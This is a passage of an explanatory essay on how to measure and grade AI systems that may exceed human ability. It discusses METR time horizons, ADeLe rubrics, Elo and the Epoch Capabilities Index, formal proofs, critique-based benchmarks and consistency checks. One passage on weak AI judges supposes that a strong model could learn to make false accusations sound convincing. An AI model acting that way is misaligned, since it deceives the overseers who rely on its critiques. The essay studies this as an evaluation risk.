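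An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler has asked for the data to check this. Suppose the times for one-hour tasks are right, but a task recorded as taking 32 hours would take a typical professional 64. Going from one-hour tasks to that task would then require six doublings instead of five. If AI made that progress in 18 months, the doubling time would be 3 months, not 3.6.

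People do surprisingly badly on this scale themselves. If we count all the attempts by METR's human testers and fit the same kind of curve, their 50% horizon is shorter than the 138 minutes that GPT-5 had in the first version. Professionals often work on a single problem for weeks, but a task is rated at two hours because it took that long for those who succeeded, and someone else with a similar job may lack the knowledge it needs. METR has also said that its testers had weak incentives, so some may have given up on tasks they could have finished. Their success rate falls more slowly than GPT-5's as tasks get longer, and they did better than GPT-5 on tasks longer than about four and a half hours.

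A model with a horizon of a working week has therefore already far exceeded the horizon of METR's own testers, rather than matched a person who works for a week. Better-paid or more specialised testers would, however, have set a higher standard.

### Work outside the test

Human time predicts difficulty for AI only in some kinds of work. METR found little connection between human time and AI success on questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian mention that Mertens and colleagues found similar results for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a horizon means little unless we know what kind of work it covers.

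Even within one field, the choice of people matters. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems. Using a different formula for how success declines with human time left the models' rankings and the size of their horizons much the same. But the horizons depended on which human baseline the researchers used and which problems they included.

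METR's software tasks are also tidier than most programming jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and they require no knowledge of the project's history. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

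People can easily overlook these limits when they share the chart. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often post it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such expectations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. According to Faisal, Naam's figures for the horizon at 80% success are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the horizons that METR's scale would imply for the same models, and got roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign them than on those in METR's original set.

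Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself. Naam's METR figures are extrapolations, not measurements, and employees can assign tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the assigned tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. That would shorten the 80% horizon of the agent in the worked example from 1.6 hours to about 20 minutes, with no change in its ability. This is a factor of about five, and the gap is a factor of 33, so impossible tasks at that rate would not explain the gap by themselves.

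### Tasks that nobody has finished

Before the November update, experts had already estimated the human times for 29% of the 228 tasks, because METR had no valid measurements for them. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and these 31 tasks determine the horizons of the strongest models.

Timing more long tasks would take a lot of work. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so a year after models reach a one-week horizon, testing their successors would require tasks of about ten weeks. METR has typically had about four people attempt each task. At that rate, timing one ten-week task would take 40 weeks of work, and timing 31 of them would take one person about 25 years. By the time the results were in, the tasks might be too short to measure the newest models.

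An expert's estimate costs much less, but an error of a factor of two misplaces a task by one doubling, as much as the leading models gain in 3.6 months. Nguyen and Fithian add that even accurate times might not help. The steady relation between human time and AI difficulty covers tasks of up to about 30 hours and may not continue beyond that. Difficulty could stop rising with time again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or start rising much faster.

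METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that no person has completed has no human time under its rule. When an AI system proves a long-open conjecture, the decades that mathematicians spent on it do not show how much longer they would have needed. An expert could guess another five years or another fifty, but no experiment could check the guess now that the proof is known.

Evaluators can still compare AI systems on tasks that no person has been timed on. An item response model requires only a record of which systems solved which tasks, so it can estimate ability beyond the longest task anyone has timed. Converting those estimates into hours requires completion times from people who have finished tasks of similar difficulty.

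## Can a scale rest on task demands or on contests between models?

Evaluators have no human completion times for work that nobody has finished, but they can describe how much of each ability the work requires or compare AI systems with one another. In chess, a coach might call a position hard because a player has to see twelve moves ahead, while a tournament organiser records who won. Neither approach requires a person who could have found the winning moves, so either could support a scale that continues past the best person.

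### Rating what a question requires

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, is a fuller version of the coach's approach. Lexin Zhou and colleagues published it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, April 2026). They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing six levels of one demand, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to complete, which make it harder without requiring more skill. For example, ten simple sums in one question are harder to get entirely right than one sum, but the arithmetic is the same.

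One of their examples is a logic puzzle. It states that all A are B and that some B are C, that no C are D and that all D are E, and it asks how A relates to E. (Nothing follows, because A could lie inside E, outside it or partly inside.) The puzzle would go through four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the puzzle and one rubric, reasons through them and gives a whole number from 0 to 5. It repeats this for all 18 rubrics. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the puzzle may be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds.
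2. The model under test answers the puzzle, and two language models compare its answer with the correct one.
3. The result joins those of other questions at level 4 for logical reasoning, provided that the puzzle has no demand above 4. This condition keeps out questions that the model might fail for another reason, such as not knowing enough chemistry.
4. The evaluator plots the model's success rate at each level of logical reasoning and fits an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%.

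DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, has a logical reasoning ability of 4.3, so it should have a slightly better than even chance of solving the puzzle if no other demand lowers its odds.

Unlike the percentage of correct answers, an ability estimated this way hardly depends on the mix of questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of a set of natural science questions correctly, and its estimated ability was 4.3. If evaluators put 500 copies of each level-5 question into the set, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at level 5 would not change, and neither would its estimated ability.

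### Predicting success and checking benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and gave the questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 was the strongest. For each model, they trained a program to predict from a question's demand levels whether the model would answer it correctly.

They report the results as an AUROC, the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that a model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On new questions from familiar tasks, the program averaged 0.84, as did a language model trained on the full text of the questions. When the researchers held back whole tasks, the program scored 0.81 and the language model 0.79. When they held back whole benchmarks, the program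 fell to 0.75, and the language model's score fell much further. The demand levels therefore capture much of what makes an unfamiliar question hard for a model, but on new benchmarks the program still ranks one pair in four the wrong way round.

Microsoft's article *ADeLe* reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks. That figure is probably the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which isn't a percentage of correct predictions.

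The levels also allow a check on construct validity. If a benchmark is meant to measure logical reasoning, its questions should span widely different levels of logical reasoning and require little else. Zhou and colleagues count a benchmark as sensitive to a demand if the average level is at least 2 and the standard deviation is at least 1. They count it as specific if every demand outside its stated purpose averages below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. The table gives some examples.

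| Benchmark | Stated purpose | Demands to which it is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about the timing of events | Everyday knowledge |
| SAT | Critical thinking and problem solving | How unusual the question is |
| OmniMath | Mathematics at Olympiad level | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention, picking out relevant information |

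A benchmark can fail the sensitivity condition and still be relevant to its stated purpose. A test whose questions are all at level 3 for logical reasoning would fail because its levels don't vary, even though nobody could pass it without reasoning. It would show whether a model is above or below level 3, but not by how much. The list of failures also depends on the chosen thresholds of 2 and 1.

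Demand levels help explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B scores 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, which their creators both describe as tests of mathematical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question is at level 2 for quantitative reasoning and level 1 for logical reasoning, while OlymMATH Hard has levels around 4 and 5. Together, the scores fit a model that can reason up to a little above level 4, whereas the first alone would suggest that it can reason and the second that it can't.

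### How general are the levels?

Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as independent of any population, because one model's ability doesn't change when other models take the test. This is an advantage over percentiles, but people still shaped the scales in several ways, beginning with the list of abilities. The researchers drew on work about humans, animals and machines, and included only abilities that people can understand from a plain-language description. An ability or weakness that nobody has thought of therefore has no rubric, and KataGo's trouble with rings would have had none before 2022.

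People also had to check GPT-4o's ratings. Five of the study's authors rated 900 combinations of question and rubric, three people to each, and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings scored an average of 0.86 against theirs on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement. Zhou and colleagues attribute some disagreements to raters not knowing enough to judge especially hard questions. This problem will grow if the scales go higher, since a person who can't follow a question can't easily say how much reasoning it takes.

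The spacing of the levels was also based on people. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 roughly follow schooling from elementary school to graduate study. The researchers noticed that about one person in 10^(level − 1) could answer questions at a given level, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5, and they adopted this as a rule of thumb for every scale. When Romero and colleagues estimated the figures for the world's population, they found that the factor between levels varied widely from one ability to another.

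Zhou and colleagues also describe their scales as ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. They explain this in terms of log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure), which should halve when the level doubles. On an ordinary logistic curve, however, log-odds fall by a fixed amount with each level. For a model with ability 4 and slope 1, they are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4. The curves therefore give meaning to differences between levels, but not to ratios such as "twice as demanding".

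The scale for measuring advanced AI is weakest at the top. Level 5+ covers everything from 5 upwards, and the researchers had few good questions at that level. According to the ADeLe Team, the curve for attention uses only 19 such questions, compared with 699 for natural science. The best models still answered some level 5+ questions correctly, so their estimated abilities are extrapolated above 5. To make every curve eventually fall, the researchers added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight. If a model answered nearly everything correctly up to level 5, its estimated ability would depend mostly on that point. Today's leading models are far stronger than o1, so measuring them requires levels 6 and above, with descriptions and questions for each.

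José Hernández-Orallo, one of ADeLe's developers, has also returned to the idea, used in the 1998 letter series, of calculating a question's difficulty instead of rating it. *Artificiality's First Exam* uses series such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia", and the test-taker has to find the rule (here, the countries around the Mediterranean, clockwise) and continue the series. The examiner starts from the rule, so nobody has to solve the question first. The difficulty is the number of bits needed to describe the rule to a small language model given the start of the series, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens that model uses to apply the rule. Each additional bit doubles the effort of an ideal search through possible rules.

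The scores of the twelve models tested fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The hardest questions were about 190 bits beyond the strongest model, so the scale has ample room to measure stronger models. But, as with other estimates of this kind, the calculated difficulty is only an upper limit, and it depends on the reference machine, here a language model. The test also covers only one kind of task, finding and continuing patterns.

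### Is what is hard for people hard for machines?

Because people wrote the rubrics, ADeLe works best if machines find the same things difficult as people do. Romero and colleagues argue that the errors of people and AI systems correlate when researchers have a good measure of difficulty. They cite results on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where models' success rates fall smoothly as the problems get harder. Results on individual questions are much more mixed.

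*The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on 200 Dutch word puzzles, grouped by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved 46.8% of the puzzles with three correct judgments and 17.8% of those with none, so the puzzles that were harder for people were broadly harder for it too. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles with no correct judgments. The researchers looked through these puzzles and found no single reason for its success.

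In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models answered 60% of French trivia questions correctly at the beginner level, 52% at the middle level and 48% at the expert level. The researchers then gave five French speakers the questions on the models' six best and six worst topics. The French speakers did gradually worse as the questions got harder, but the models scored close to chance on their worst topics at every level, including the easiest. Someone who has never studied opera has probably still heard of a famous one, whereas a model may have seen very little text on a topic that local people talk about every day.

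Averaging over many models can make human and model difficulty seem to match more closely than they do for any single model. *FriendBench* (2026) asked people and 26 models to judge how well two people knew each other. For audio recordings, the pairs that people found hard were also hard for the models as a group. With only the most accurate model for each format, the correlation between human and model difficulty was 0.45 for video, 0.19 for audio and about zero for text.

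*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) provides the strongest evidence against a difficulty scale shared by humans and models. It estimated how hard questions were from the results of many models, and on most datasets found little or no positive correlation with human measures of difficulty. However, some of the human measures were experts' ratings or counts of reasoning steps, which may be poor guides to what people get wrong.

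Other disagreements can't have that explanation, because they involve people's results. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), 83.4% of people found the word "loll" in letter puzzles that contained it, but models missed it 98.3% of the time. Models usually process tokens, not letters, which may make unusual spellings hard for them to find. Puzzle difficulty also seemed to match more closely between models than between any model and people, although the researchers warn that the two comparisons used somewhat different measures.

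Human difficulty therefore predicts model performance fairly well on large groups of questions but poorly on single questions. It is least informative for systems that outdo people. All 43 of the hardest Dutch puzzles have the same human score, zero out of three, yet some were easy for GPT-5.6 Sol and others were not. ADeLe partly avoids this problem by using 18 demands and training a separate predictor for each model, which can learn that one model fails for lack of knowledge and another for lack of attention. But it would probably rate a puzzle containing "loll" as undemanding and predict that a model would solve it.

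### Rating players by their games

A scale based on contests needs no judgment about why something is hard. The best-known example is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess player Arpad Elo developed around 1960. It predicts a player's average score per game, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, from the difference *d* between the two ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

After each game, the winner takes points from the loser. A player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is often about 20. With K = 20, a player gains 10 points for beating an equal opponent but only 0.2 for beating one rated 800 points lower, because the expected score was already 0.99.

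| Difference in rating | Expected score | Points dropped in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 200 | 76% | 24 |
| 400 | 91% | 9 |
| 800 | 99% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.3 |

This is why games against people soon stopped being useful for rating chess programs. Suppose one program is rated 800 points above the world champion and another 1,000 points above. If each plays the champion 100 times, the first will score about 99 and the second will probably score 100, and luck could easily reverse that order. If the programs play each other 100 times, the better one should score about 76. Testers therefore let chess programs play one another, often for thousands of games.

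Ratings can keep rising as long as each new program plays others of similar strength. On one well-known list, the program Stockfish has a rating above 3,600. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The difference between these two ratings doesn't measure the gap in strength, because they come from separate groups of players. Elo predictions use only rating differences, so testers could add 500 points to every program's rating without changing the predictions for games between programs. Linking the two lists takes games between people and programs, and the most useful ones would involve weak programs that people can still beat.

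A chain of games also works only if differences in strength add up along it. If program A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula predicts that A will beat C even more often. That kind of prediction failed for KataGo and its attacker.

Contests between models also have a ceiling, set by perfect play rather than human ability. Most experts believe chess is a draw with perfect play. The best programs already draw most of their games from the normal starting position, so testers often begin from positions that favour one side. Two perfect programs would still tie over a pair of such games, with each playing both sides, and the results wouldn't show whether one had used a thousandth of the other's computing power.

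### From opponents to questions

A chess website can treat a puzzle as an opponent. If a player solves it, the player's rating rises and the puzzle's falls. After many attempts, players and puzzles have ratings on one scale, even if the players never play each other. Item response models, like the one Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's results, work on the same principle.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks. Their formula for the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* is:

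score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If C and D are equal, the predicted score is 50%.

To see how this connects, or "stitches", benchmarks, suppose α is 1 for both an easy benchmark and a hard one. Model A takes only the easy one, model C takes only the hard one, and each scores 73%. Their results can't be compared until model B takes both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, B is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's, so their difficulties are 3 units apart. Since A and C are each 1 unit above the benchmark they took, C is 3 units more capable than A.

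The real data contained 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer found the values of α, C and D that fitted those scores best. The results mostly matched what users thought of the models, with GPT-5 at 2.65 and the original GPT-4 at 1.60.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index covers coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. The table shows some ECI values. Those for GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the record of 174 comes from *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

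| Model | ECI |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 (by definition) |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 (by definition) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding the same number to all of them changes no prediction. Nor does multiplying every C and D by a constant, if every α is divided by the same constant. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the group chose the public index's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

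"Twice as capable" therefore has no meaning on the index. If Epoch AI subtracted 126 from every value, GPT-5 would have 24 and Fable 5.2 would have 48, twice as much, but the predicted scores on every benchmark would stay the same. Differences do have a meaning if the formula is right. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, a slightly bigger step than the 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Rates of progress are differences too, so Epoch AI can compare them. The leading models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

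The size of a one-point difference is harder to interpret. Epoch AI describes an 8-point gap as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which helps only people who have used both. Ho and colleagues also compared their estimates with METR's time horizons and found a close relation (R² = 0.85), with a rise of about 0.19 on their original scale corresponding to a doubling of the horizon. This relation can be used to convert the index into human working time, but the data support the conversion only where METR has reliable horizons.

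A single number also leaves out differences between kinds of work. On a version of the index that uses only mathematics, GPT-6 Astra has a record 170, but on the software engineering version Fable 5.1 leads it by 167 to 164. Ho and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in Claude models, which did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one with images. The position of a model with uneven abilities therefore depends partly on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch AI includes.

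The ADeLe Team, whose method competes with the index, objects that the index's scale depends on the models and benchmarks in the pool and shifts as these change. Epoch AI tries to limit the shift by keeping its two reference models at 130 and 150. This fixes the scale's zero and unit, but new data can still change every other model's score.

The scale is least certain at the top, where it matters most for advanced AI. When nearly all models fail a new benchmark, their scores give little information about how hard it is, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. Perfect scores are also a problem, because a logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. An evaluator can replace it with 99% or 99.9%, but the log-odds are 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. In 2026 Epoch AI adopted a new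 statistical method, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. In November, Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results now depend on which value replaces a perfect score.

### Measuring a system that outdoes everyone

Suppose a new system is better at mathematics than any person. Evaluators could use demand levels to describe the kind of problem it solves half the time and to predict how it will do on a problem no system has tried, but they would first need rubrics for the higher levels and raters who can apply them. With the ECI, they could report that the system is 10 points ahead of its predecessor without explaining what makes any problem hard. Readers would know that the improvement was half the gap between Claude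 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but not which problems the system could now solve.

Both methods need problems that the system sometimes fails. The ECI and other item response models also need problems that some system sometimes solves. *Artificiality's First Exam* points out that these models can't predict the difficulty of a question that nobody has solved yet. If every system scores zero on a set of open conjectures, the model can't distinguish those that will be resolved next month from those that will stay open for a century. A rater might be able to, if the rubric described the right demands, although mathematicians have often been wrong about which conjectures were close to a proof.

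The methods also differ in how they handle unexpected abilities. If a chess program starts winning with a kind of play no coach has described, its Elo rating will rise immediately, though someone would have to study the games to see what was new about them, as with AlphaGo's 37th move. ADeLe would register the ability only if it helped the program answer questions that had already been rated, and even then might attribute it to the wrong demand.

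## How can work be graded when people cannot check it?

Demand levels, Elo-type ratings and capability indices all start from a record of which answers were right. Someone has to supply that record, and this gets harder as the questions approach the limits of what people know. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, describe a "post-comprehension regime" in which ordinary benchmarks no longer detect significant improvements. At least one of four conditions holds in it:

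- People cannot reliably write questions that the best models find hard.
- People cannot confirm a reference answer, even if a model proposes one.
- People cannot judge a solution as a whole.
- People cannot label questions by difficulty, because they can't tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

Evaluators can still grade some work under these conditions, but the methods differ greatly in what a good grade guarantees.

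### Formal proof

Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee, since every step follows rules exact enough for a program to check. Lean is a widely used language and checker for such proofs. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, with Lean versions, of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979.

The conjecture is about formulas such as the permanent of a square table of numbers. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) uses a table with the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. There are six ways to pick one number from each row without using a column twice. Multiplying the numbers in each pick and adding the six products gives the permanent, 450. Putting a minus sign in front of three of the products gives the determinant, which is 0 here.

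A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion such products. The determinant has shortcuts that avoid nearly all of this work. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that even the best known method for the permanent takes work that keeps doubling as the table grows. The November proofs establish that no method limited to additions and multiplications can compute the permanent efficiently, because the work eventually outgrows every fixed power of the number of rows.

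*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. Lean has checked each step, so people can know that the theorem in the file is true without following the argument. Someone still has to confirm that it is the theorem people meant. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out that a formal version could omit a premise or change a definition and still pass Lean's check.

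This conjecture is easy to misstate in that way. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. A formal statement that the permanent is hard in every number system would be false, and a proof for these systems has to use a different formula. It would be worse for a grader if someone defined "efficient" so strictly that no method qualified, because the theorem would then be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of it.

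Reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading a proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the paper for that step is 199 pages long, while the formal statement of the result takes nine lines and uses a standard definition from Lean's library. Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of the results, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

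In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he released the proof only as millions of lines of Lean, and that a version in ordinary mathematical prose would run to about 60,000 pages. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof, which shows that a proof can be graded as correct before anyone understands it.

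Marro and colleagues doubt that formal proof can solve the problem generally. They argue that putting a proof into Lean often takes more effort than finding it, but this is out of date. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, largely by itself, wrote a formal proof of that theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines. Marro and colleagues also argue that a very long formal proof forces people to trust the AI that wrote it. This is mostly wrong, since Lean checks a long proof by the same rules as a short one, and people have to trust Lean and the formal statement of the theorem rather than the AI.

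Their stronger point is that formal proof covers only a small share of problems. Of the 57,410 open problems listed on the website Left to Solve, only 1,939 (3.4%) have been stated in Lean. Outside mathematics, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). But such proofs cover only the properties someone thought to state, and most work outside mathematics and software has no exact statement to prove.

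### Answers that are quick to check

Some answers are objects that anyone can test, so they need no long proof. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move points using polynomials. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y) slides points sideways without changing any area, and the map to (x − y², y) undoes it. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space at each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the polynomial map has a polynomial inverse.

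By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A reader can check it by computing the map's Jacobian determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

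Mathematical records can be graded the same way. The rank of an elliptic curve is the number of independent solutions it has in fractions. On the curve y² = x³ − 2, a standard procedure generates every solution from x = 3, y = 5, so the rank is 1. To show that a curve has rank at least 32, a researcher presents 32 solutions, and a computer confirms that they fit the equation and that none of them follows from the others. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026.

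Human ability does not limit how high this record can go, and possibly nothing does, because nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. The record is less useful as a measure of AI because the three extra ranks also reflect human ingenuity and computing power. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

Quick checks work only when a person or computer can test the answer directly. Of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues count only 78 that the model settled with a counterexample. Most of the other results are general arguments, which a person or computer has to check step by step.

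### Surviving criticism

Even if nobody can confirm a long solution, a reader may be able to recognise an error in it once someone points to the right line. Marro and colleagues built a benchmark on this difference. Its steps are:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. The other models look for faults in both, and a single confirmed fault removes the question.
2. A second model answers the question. If it gives up, it loses.
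3. The first model either accepts the answer, in which case the second model wins, or names a specific error. An answer too obscure to check counts as faulty.
4. The two models debate the alleged error, and the remaining models judge it. If the judges disagree, a person decides.

One question was about when the squares of an operator's eigenvalues have a finite sum, and why this matters. An operator is roughly an infinite table of numbers, and its eigenvalues are numbers that describe how it stretches things. The condition in the answer was right, but the square root of the sum was wrongly called the "trace norm". The critic replied that this is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, and that the trace norm adds the sizes of the eigenvalues without squaring them. For an operator whose only non-zero eigenvalues are 3 and 4, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is 5 and the trace norm is 7.

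Five of the six judges upheld the objection. GPT-3.5 rejected it, although it called the critique valid in its explanation. The disagreement left the decision to a person, who needed to know only two definitions, not how to solve the problem.

In the experiment, eight models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. Of these 352 questions, 271 passed the first step, and the seven other models attempted each one. The answerers won 1,226 of the 1,897 contests. People had to settle only 44 disputes over these answers. An Elo-type model then estimated each AI model's strength at answering and at setting questions.

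Scores calculated from part of the data correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes on questions left out, compared with 65% for always predicting that the answerer would win. Rewriting the prompts hardly changed the ranking. The answering scores also agreed with results from three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85.

The agreement with competitions is weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the models were strong and four were weak, with a wide gap between the groups. A test that separated the groups correctly but ordered the models within each group at random would still have an average correlation of 0.76. The experiment therefore shows that the method can tell strong models from weak ones, but provides much less evidence that it can rank the strong ones, which is what evaluators need it to do.

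Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with each model in turn, to simulate people judging systems far beyond them. The rankings barely changed, even with GPT-3.5 as the judge. It answered only 16% of questions correctly but judged 95% of critiques correctly, if we take the verdicts of the much stronger GPT-5.4 as the truth. But more than nine in ten of the alleged errors in the experiment were real. A weak judge might do worse against a strong model that had learned to make false accusations sound convincing.

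An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong, because it has only withstood a particular set of critics with a limited budget. When the researchers compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question, GPT-5.4 judged 4.2% of the pairs incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. The low rate for leading models is encouraging, but if every model has the same blind spot, as several Go programs did with rings, their wrong answers will agree and no critic will object. Evaluators can rerun the old questions with stronger critics, which may lower some scores years later.

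### Contradictions

When no critic can find the error in an answer, an evaluator can ask related questions and look for answers that cannot all be true. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tried this first on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person. Leela rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

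Rotating or mirroring a chess position without pawns or castling can't change who is winning. In 200,000 such positions, doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but once Black had made that move, Leela put the chance at 0%. A beginner can see that at least one of these two estimates must be wrong, without knowing which.

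The researchers then asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts of events that had not happened yet. The table gives the share of tests with a strong contradiction, meaning one that scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
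| Forecasts for later years move only in the possible direction (a 100-metre record can't get slower) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| The chance that two events both happen is the same whichever one the calculation starts from | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row overstates the difference between the rules. Its measure takes a square root, so a gap of only 0.04 between the two calculated chances counts as strong.

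In a legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. People can recognize this inconsistency as an error without knowing which bail decisions are correct.

These models are old, and newer ones may contradict themselves less. But consistency checks can show only that a system is unreliable, not how able it is. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance, whatever else happens, satisfies the three probability rules without knowing anything about the events. Training a model to pass one check also may not help it pass others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong contradictions of the first kind fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those from rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

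### Unsolved problems as a benchmark

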